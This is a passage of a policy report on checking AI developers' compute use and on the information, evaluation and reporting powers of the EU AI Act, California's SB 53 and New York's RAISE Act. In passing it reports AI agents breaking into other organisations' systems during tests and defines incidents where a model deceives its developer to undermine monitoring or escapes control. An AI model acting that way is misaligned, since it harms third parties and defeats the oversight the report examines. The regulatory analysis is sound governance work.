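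This method can find false entries but not missing ones. To find missing entries, the inspector has to start with something outside the ledger, such as a running chip on the data-centre floor, a cloud company's bill or a month of unusually high electricity use, and then look for the matching entry.

### Reading records without copying them

A competitor could learn from a scheduler log what Larkmoor is working on, so Larkmoor has good reason to keep copies off government computers. Inspectors can do most of their checking at its offices. Baker and colleagues take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model, because its inspectors check the logs of measuring devices on site while the facility's owner supervises. An inspector at Larkmoor could read the log on the company's own machine, with codes in place of project names, and ask for the real names only for the entries in the sample.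 The inspector would leave with totals, a list of what was checked, and any discrepancies.

The regulator still needs to know that the log Larkmoor opens in September is the one it used for its July filing. Larkmoor can prove this with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing one entry in the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash. Larkmoor sends the regulator the hash in July and keeps the log. In September the inspector recalculates the hash from the log on the screen and compares the two. A match shows that Larkmoor has not altered the log since July, but the log could already have been false then.

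Baker and colleagues suggest a similar precaution for interviews. An employee reads the company's statement about her own project on a supervised computer, with the screen turned away from both the inspector and the company's representative. She then tells the inspector whether the statement matches what she knows. The inspector learns of an error without reading the company's secrets, and the company finds it harder to intimidate the employee.

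Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive anonymised reports between visits on how the chips are used. The findings of later inspections should match these reports.

An inspector who takes no copies has little evidence to show a court. The law could let the inspector have a disputed record sealed on site so that neither side can change it. The regulator could then demand the record with an information order.

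### Rerunning part of a training run

Most of the technical proposals assume a clever opponent, often a rival government. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the design that much of the later work builds on. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model parameters held in their memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check that the transcript leads to the copies those chips had saved. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that a company could not hide any.

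Shavit offered this as a list of problems to solve and not as a finished system. *SciCheck* (2026) fills in one part, the random check of a declared run:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments and saves the model at the start and end of each, with a record of the data used.
2. It publishes a hash that commits it to all these files.
3. Only then does a random draw decide which segments the checker will examine.
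4. The checker loads the model from the start of each chosen segment, repeats the training and measures how close the result comes to the saved end point.

The checker looks for a close result and not an identical one, because chips can round numbers in a different order each time.

Suppose Larkmoor's run has 10,000 segments and the checker repeats 30 of them. If Larkmoor invented a tenth of the segments, the checker has a 96 percent chance of repeating at least one of the invented ones. The work takes 0.3 percent of the original computing, or about 210,000 chip-hours, which would cost $420,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A regulator could afford that, but it would need a secure cluster large enough to run the model. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed such clusters as still needing development, along with tests for data designed to fool a partial rerun.

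Even a perfect rerun shows only that the declared training took place as described. It cannot reveal a second run for which the developer kept no transcript, so the regulator would still need the ledger.

### Telling what a chip is doing, and where

Training and ordinary use produce different patterns in a chip's power draw, temperature and memory traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the counters built into Nvidia chips to tell training from other work, and were right 98.2 percent of the time across nine types of chip. The counters do not reveal the model or its data. But the result depends on nobody tampering with the readings, and a developer controls the software on its own machines.

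An outside sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They tested a single chip in a laboratory, and fitting and guarding probes across a data centre would be a much larger job. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) explores a third approach for cases where the inspector trusts neither the chip nor its operator, which is to give the chip test calculations to see how busy it is.

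These methods have been demonstrated, but even a small error rate matters at this scale. Rahman and Tajdari's method wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. If 60,000 of Larkmoor's chips were being used to answer questions, the method would produce roughly 1,800 false alarms at any moment. It is better suited to checking whether the ledger's proportions look right, or choosing which machines to inspect, than to accusing anyone.

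A location check uses a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second, so a reply that arrives after ten thousandths means that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, gave location features built into chips their lowest rating for readiness, but found no technical obstacle to tracking shipments or inspecting data centres. A year later, Avellar and Grunewald reported a rudimentary prototype on the H100 and a version under development at Nvidia. Location checks would help to show that Larkmoor's chips are roughly where the company reported them to be, but not what the chips are doing.

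The most ambitious idea, which is still only a proposal, would largely automate the ledger. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that issue a receipt for each job without revealing its contents. An operator could then show that it had not carried out a large training run by producing receipts that add up to the data centre's full capacity, with none from such a run.

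Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around most of the technical checks until much more research is done, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes need little preparation. A domestic regulator can manage with weaker technology than a treaty would need, because it can also demand documents, question staff and prosecute people who lie.

### Knowing the cloud customer

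Cloud companies could check who their customers are before renting them large numbers of chips, as banks do before opening accounts. Avellar and Grunewald describe a thorough version of this check for chip exporters. The seller collects the buyer's legal name, owners, directors, locations and intended use, checks them against sanctions lists, and searches company records for hidden links. Exporters already do simpler checks, so this needs no new technology.

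The main benefit of compute reports would be to connect accounts that have the same owner. If three companies with different names each rent 20,000 chips and have the same owner, the regulator should see one developer with 60,000. No cloud company can see this when the accounts are with different providers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share warning signs with one another, as financial firms do to catch fraud, and report each large customer's total compute use to the government or an accredited auditor twice a year. A well-prepared front company with a plausible business could still avoid detection.

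As of July 2026, American export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, although officials could attach conditions to chip export licences. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give them clearer authority. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that identity checks suit training better than ordinary use, because training customers are few and commit to long jobs. Checking identities is much harder for a provider that answers huge numbers of short, automated requests.

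### What an accurate ledger leaves out

Even if every line of Larkmoor's ledger is correct, its new model could still be dangerous. Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do and gives almost no information about whether the developer has made it safe. Ansari argues that capability increasingly depends on what happens after training, including the addition of software that lets a model use tools and remember earlier work. On this view, a compute threshold is a useful first screen for choosing which models to test, but officials still have to test them.

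The ledger also covers only the chips a regulator knows about. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the features his scheme needed, and that governments might be unable to find many of them. Spreading training over many sites weakens rules based on the size of a single cluster.

As methods improve, training a model to a given level of ability takes less computing, so the run gradually becomes harder to pick out from the experiments in a developer's ledger. Suppose the computing needed halves every year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> in three years, or 1 percent of Larkmoor's current annual capacity instead of 8. Larkmoor would probably have bought more chips by then, which would make the run an even smaller share of its ledger.

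## The European Union's power to request information and evaluate models

An official checking Larkmoor's ledger would need legal authority to demand its logs, and the European Union has had some of that authority since 2 August 2026. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office and can demand documents from a developer, test the model, require changes and impose fines.

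### What developers report without being asked

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is a tenth of the main threshold in the American draft. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Training has become so fast that the second condition can require notice before training starts. With 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, Larkmoor would pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about three days. If it approved the run a month earlier, the notice would be due before the run began.

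Larkmoor can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk if nobody reported it or if it is below the threshold. It must publish a list of the models it considers to pose a systemic risk.

A developer sends this notice once for each model, and the Act requires no regular reports on chips or chip-hours. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, and to provide it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must include the compute and energy used in training. The Commission can prescribe how to calculate both figures, which would settle the counting questions that the American draft left open.

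Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also test the models for weaknesses and misuse, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines that hold them from attack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that the Commission's full enforcement powers over models already on the market before August 2025 start only in August 2027.

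### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act gives little detail on what makes documentation or a risk assessment good. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, provides much of that detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

The Code's chapter on transparency includes a standard model documentation form. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit such risks, then sends the AI Office a report on each model with the test results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Article 55 requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for a first report,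 depending on the harm.

The framework must also specify who in the company is responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, providing support and monitoring, and checking that the whole system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of this part of the Code, concentrates on these four roles on the grounds that they are the least clear. Knowing who holds them could help an official with a strange test result find the person who can explain it.

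A developer that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties and faces the same powers, but it has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way, while a signatory can point to the Code. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. For officials, the main difference is probably that a non-signatory's reports are harder to compare with those of other developers, because it can describe its training accurately but in its own format, as the American railways did with their accounts.

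### One request, from opening to fine

Suppose Larkmoor sells its model in Europe, and the AI Office wants to know how the company keeps AI agents inside their test environment. The office can talk with the company before making a formal request, which the Act calls a structured dialogue, but it doesn't have to. A formal request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The Commission can ask for Larkmoor's technical documentation or any other information it needs to assess whether the company is complying. The article doesn't require the Commission to suspect a breach, so in this respect its power resembles the one the FTC used against the salt companies.

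The people legally authorised to represent Larkmoor must answer. Its lawyers can send the answer, but Larkmoor remains responsible for any errors in it. The Act sets no standard time limit for answering. Under the Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), Larkmoor can ask for more time before the deadline if it gives good reasons.

If Larkmoor ignores the request, or sends an incomplete, incorrect or misleading answer, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence is much easier to prove than the wilful failure that the American draft's parent statute required, so Larkmoor has a reason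 to check its answer for mistakes.

The penalty for delay is less clear. Article 101 refers to a "periodic penalty payment", normally a sum that grows until a company complies, but does not specify the rate or when the Commission can impose the payment. A developer that expects a fine anyway might therefore gain little by answering sooner.

Article 92 lets the Commission move from requesting documents to testing models. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate the model if Larkmoor's answers were insufficient to assess compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, whether or not those answers were sufficient. The Act specifically mentions a warning from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the office, as a reason to do so.

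The Commission can require every level of access to a model that Larkmoor's own employees have. Its decision can cover the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, and can let evaluators inspect and change the system's state while they use it. The Commission can also make Larkmoor switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider their contracts with developers over at least the previous twelve months.

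If the evaluation finds a serious risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require Larkmoor to reduce it. The Commission can also require the company to restrict the model's sale, or to withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the article lets the Commission require compliance with Article 53, on documentation, and Article 54, on representatives in the EU, but does not mention Article 55. The Commission can fine a company for breaching Article 55, but it seems to need an evaluation before it can require specific safety measures. Larkmoor could avoid a long dispute by offering to fix the problem, and the Commission could then make that offer binding.

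If the Commission sees an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send Larkmoor its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to submit a reply of up to 50 pages. Larkmoor's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file if they agree to keep it confidential. The Court of Justice of the European Union can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine, and each new information request restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

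### Officials can enter for a chatbot but not for its model

Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the procedural rules let officials enter a developer's premises to investigate a general-purpose model. The power to demand access to hosting infrastructure comes closest, but its purpose is to evaluate the model, and the rules do not mention entering a building.

The Act contains a power of entry for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot rather than the trained model inside. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, added this power, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* sets out. It covers, among others, systems that a company builds on its own model, which the AI Office alone supervises, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits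 powers* compares the inspection powers to those in EU competition law, under which officials have long searched company offices for evidence of price-fixing.

| | General-purpose model | AI system built on the company's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer a request | Yes | Only if the AI Office makes it by formal decision |
| Technical access | Parameters, source code, hosting infrastructure | Access to the system, with explanations |
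| Entry to premises | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Questioning staff during a visit | No | Yes |
| Copying and sealing records on site | No | Yes |

The AI Office can inspect only premises in the EU, which is a major limit because the largest American developers do much of their research in the United States. An inspector visiting a sales office in Dublin might find nobody who had worked on training. The AI Office must get a judge's permission where national law requires it. The judge can check that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive but cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary.

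An inspection of a chatbot might still help in a case about its model. Under Article 75a, officials may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the rules on models are part of the same Act. A developer would probably object, reasonably, that the Commission was using one power to get around the limits of another.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because the 29th was a Saturday. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn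 that weekend, but she had told Euractiv about them earlier, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The Commission asked some companies about safety and security, and others about copyright. On 1 September a spokesman confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests but would not name them, as Boursorama reported in *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the security questions and about twenty had received the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, which is hard to reconcile with her figures.

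The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission also sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work, which should make their test results easier to compare.

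The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already disclosed documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act defines a model's provider as a company that places the model on the market, but a developer may be testing a model it has not yet released. The same difficulty would arise with T-2, which Tarnfield used only internally.

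Mätzler reports that the requests were headed "Simple request for information", which is confusing because under Article 75a a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91 makes no such exception for models. The Commission would have done better to choose a different title, but a developer that ignored a request because of its title would be taking a serious risk.

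Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing the answers. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). An evaluation under Article 92 would be the natural next step if an answer proved inadequate.

### Can the AI Office know what to ask?

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission explains why the AI Office prefers to settle questions through technical discussions and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, and the Office has held such discussions with them since 2025. Companies may speak more openly to officials who are not preparing a case against them, and the possibility of a large fine gives them a reason to take the discussions seriously.

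The AI Office also has several ways to learn that something is wrong. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. The office has set up a tool for whistleblowers. The scientific panel, which has 60 members according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, can send a formal alert if a simple majority agrees.

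Critics doubt that the office has enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be about five for each company that received a request in August, and some of them would have to run the test environments. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complaining of Europe's "silence" after the July attack on Hugging Face. The August requests partly answered that complaint, but the office needs far more specialists to judge the replies than to send the questions.

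Even with more staff, the AI Office would still have to specify the information it requests, so it would probably depend on an employee to tell it about a model that Larkmoor used only internally. Evaluating a released model would not reveal the internal one, however deep the access, because a model's parameters contain no record of how the company used the rest of its chips.

The Commission can also send Article 91 requests only to the model's developer. It can ask Larkmoor for its cloud bills, but the article gives it no power to get them from the cloud company. In 1992, the SEC made the mistake of getting Madoff's trading records from Madoff himself, even though it could have sought them elsewhere.

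Requests and evaluations are therefore much better suited to questions about a released model, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network. Officials can compare the developer's answer with their own test results without visiting its offices. To check compute and internal use, the Commission would need the power to question suppliers and the right to inspect records where developers keep them, though that right would be hard to enforce in California.

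In the meantime, the Commission could get some of the benefits of a periodic report by sending the ten or so most advanced developers the same questions about compute every quarter. Article 91 doesn't limit how often the Commission can ask, though each request has to be necessary for assessing compliance. Developers might challenge a permanent series of requests as a reporting duty that legislators never passed. But they would have to explain why it would be burdensome to send figures they already keep for their technical documentation.

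## Filing duties in California and New York

California already requires each large developer to give the state a confidential summary, every three months or on another schedule, of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. New York will require the same from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act does not require regular reports on the risks of using models internally. The two state laws are identical in most respects, but only New York's officials can refuse a developer's schedule, charge developers for the cost of supervision or create new reporting duties.

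California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Legislators weakened both before they were final. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what they removed from the California bill to satisfy opponents, including independent audits from 2030 and the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers it covered. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and replaced a duty to publish risk assessments of internal models with a duty to send the state confidential summaries.

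Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended, final version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. She had complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment made the act similar to California's law and cut its maximum penalties by 90%.

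| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
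| Register of large developers | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years |
| Fees from developers | No | Yes |
| Power to add reporting duties | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Who has to file

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The amended act published by the New York State Senate uses the same thresholds, but covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

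Both laws count the computing used for later adjustments as well as the original training run, so they would cover Tarnfield, the fictional developer that split its training in two. Neither law explains how to count synthetic data or repeated calculations, so a developer near the threshold can still choose the method that gives the lower total.

The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap. If Tarnfield had earned $300 million last year, it would not need to publish a safety framework or send summaries about internal use. It would have to publish a short report when it deployed a model, but both laws define deploying as making a model available to somebody else, so its internal model, T-2, would not need one. Tarnfield would still have to report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. However, the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers,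 so a state would need another law to fine it.

Low revenue is weak evidence of how dangerous a company's models are, because a new company can spend its investors' money on training long before it has many customers. The spending threshold Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed would cover such a company.

### What the public can read

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and what it does about a model that might get around the developer's controls during internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

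California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two frameworks as identical, and most companies will probably publish one document for both states. But a New York official has a better argument than a California official for rejecting a vague framework.

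Neither law sets a standard that the framework has to meet, but the developer must follow whatever it has published and can be liable for a penalty if it doesn't. This gives the developer a reason to promise little. For example, a promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise of ten days of outside testing for every model.

When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in the model card, the technical description that many developers already publish.

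Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban is not limited to official filings, so it presumably covers blog posts and interviews. It excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires executives to certify company accounts, but neither law requires an executive to certify a filing, so a developer could more easily blame an error on confusion between departments.

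A developer can black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. Neither law gives officials an automatic right to see that original.

### Summaries of internal use

The confidential summaries are the closest thing in either law to a periodic report on what a developer does out of public view. But developers must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and neither law sets how often they must do an assessment or what it must cover. A developer's own framework may commit it to regular assessments. If the framework is vague, the developer could assess its internal models once a year and have little to report in the other three quarters.

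The summaries also have no standard form. One developer might give the share of code changes that a person reviews, and another might write two pages on its safety culture. An official could learn something from each but could not compare them, the same problem the Interstate Commerce Commission had with early railway accounts.

California gives developers more control over their reporting schedules than New York does. A developer in California can tell the Office of Emergency Services in writing that it will report every six months. The schedule has to be reasonable, but the office has no stated power to reject it, so an official who disagreed would probably have to persuade the Attorney General to sue. In New York, the developer has to request the change and keep reporting every three months until the state's office agrees.

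New York's legislators seem to have made a small mistake when they copied California's confidentiality rule. The act exempts internal-use reports under section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A journalist could therefore argue that the summaries are open to the public. A court would probably disagree, because section 1422 requires a confidential way to submit them. The legislature could easily correct the section number.

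### What counts as a critical safety incident

Both laws base the definition on "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

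A developer must report any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters without authorisation, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

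Only the fourth kind can happen before any harm occurs. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody got hurt, when it would be too late for the state to warn anyone. The California committee's analysis confirms that legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that had already caused harm.

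Large financial losses can also go unreported. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and shuts down a port's computers for a week, costing $200 million but injuring nobody. The first and third categories require an injury. The second probably requires damage above $1 billion, although the phrase "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" itself sets no minimum. The developer would clearly have to report the incident only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes. This is why it is uncertain whether the AI agent incidents of summer 2026 qualified.

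California's whistleblower rules use a slightly broader definition of a critical incident, in which a theft of parameters also counts if it causes property damage or loss. The rules protect only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or dealing with the risk of critical incidents, so the broader definition affects who is protected but not what the company has to report. These employees can warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act.

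If an employee shows that such a warning contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who used it. Legislators removed the protection for contractors, even though a contractor testing a model may learn as much about it as an employee.

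New York's act has no such rules, though the state's general labour law protects many workers who report illegal or dangerous conduct. In September 2026 Attorney General Letitia James invited workers at AI companies to send her confidential complaints through a secure website, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

### When the clock starts

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident after "discovering" it. New York gives 72 hours, starting when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The reasonable-belief trigger may matter more than the shorter deadline, because it stops a developer from gaining time by investigating slowly.

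Suppose engineers find strong evidence of a critical incident on 1 March, and the company's lawyers confirm it on 10 March. The New York report is due on 4 March. The California report is due on 16 March if the engineers' finding counts as the discovery, but the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the lawyers confirmed it, which would move the deadline to 25 March. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

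The report can be very short. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the event involved internal use. A developer that learns more may amend the report but does not have to. An official might therefore hear about a serious incident within three days and never receive an explanation of its cause. New York's office could fix this, because the act specifically lists information gathered after an incident among the things new rules could require.

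### What New York adds

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and owners, and three contacts for officials. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model passes to someone else.

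The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. After a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or correct false information. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for even the smallest company on the register. The public list may have more effect, since a customer or journalist can see that a well-known developer is missing.

Large developers also share the cost of running the office, much as banks and insurers in New York pay for their own supervision. This makes the office less dependent on each year's state budget. It does not guarantee adequate funding, but legislators cannot save taxpayers much money by cutting the office's budget.

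New York's most important addition is the power to make rules. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office "may consider" further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Morrison Foerster reads this as a power to impose them. New York could then try to require a quarterly report on compute without a new law. Developers might object that legislators wanted a register of owners, not chips, and that "consider" does not mean "impose". The office would have a stronger case if it wrote a separate rule for compute instead of adding the questions to the disclosure statement.

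Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only to accept a federal incident reporting system in place of the state's own. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only legislators can make those changes. In its recommendations, the department must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers the company, which at present they mostly can't.

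### No inspections and no account of compute

Neither act gives officials the right to enter a developer's premises, read its logs or demand the full assessment behind a summary. Neither requires developers to report regularly how much compute they hold or use, even though coverage under both laws depends on compute. Each company works out for itself whether it has passed the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. New York will have the name and address of every company that registers, but not the number of chips each one has.

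The attorneys general have older powers that fill part of this gap. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, subpoena documents and testimony in an investigation. New York's Executive Law gives its Attorney General a similar power in investigations of repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. An attorney general could subpoena the unredacted version of a framework, and the rule that developers keep that version for five years is useful mainly because it makes this possible.

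An attorney general might also demand a developer's training totals to find out whether the act applied to it, and the reasoning in *Oklahoma Press* would support this. But such a demand requires an investigation, which usually starts only after somebody notices a problem. New York's Department of Financial Services has powers to investigate and examine companies, but legislators wrote them for banks, insurers and other financial businesses. A developer with no financial business would probably contest their use.

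### Filings and staff so far

California accepts critical incident reports and internal-use summaries through a secure website, where members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the website but doesn't give the number of filings. CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect that the reports are exempt from public records requests, and that the state may redact what companies call trade secrets when it shares the reports with legislators or the governor.

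California's first official figures on incidents are due from January 2027, in an annual report that must aggregate the data and omit the companies' names. New York's first such report is due a year later. SB 53 does not require California to publish anything about the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many companies send them. Because an attorney general can investigate without announcing it, a lack of published cases would not show that California has failed to enforce the law.

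New York opened its registration website on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September to help run the RAISE Act alongside existing staff from the financial regulator. Gilman was previously the chief lawyer at Theta Lake, a compliance software company, according to Finance.ua, which puts the state's budget for implementing the act at $10.4 million. The federal centre that tests advanced models receives about as much in a year, although part of New York's money will go on computer systems.

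The state has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, The Paypers reported. This could give New York some of the technical skill that a financial regulator lacks. The centre's right to test models is less clear, because the act does not require developers to give it access.

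On 17 November New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). At the end of the month she was still recruiting lawyers for it. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes a few other states that have sued or are considering lawsuits over AI agents that broke into other companies' websites, mostly under general consumer protection law rather than AI laws.

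### Is transparency enough?

Singer and colleagues defend the California approach as a way to legislate before serious harm occurs without locking in rules that may not work. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and produces evidence that later laws can use. On this view, a modest law in 2026 is more useful than a perfect one in 2030, and New York and Illinois have already copied much of the California law.

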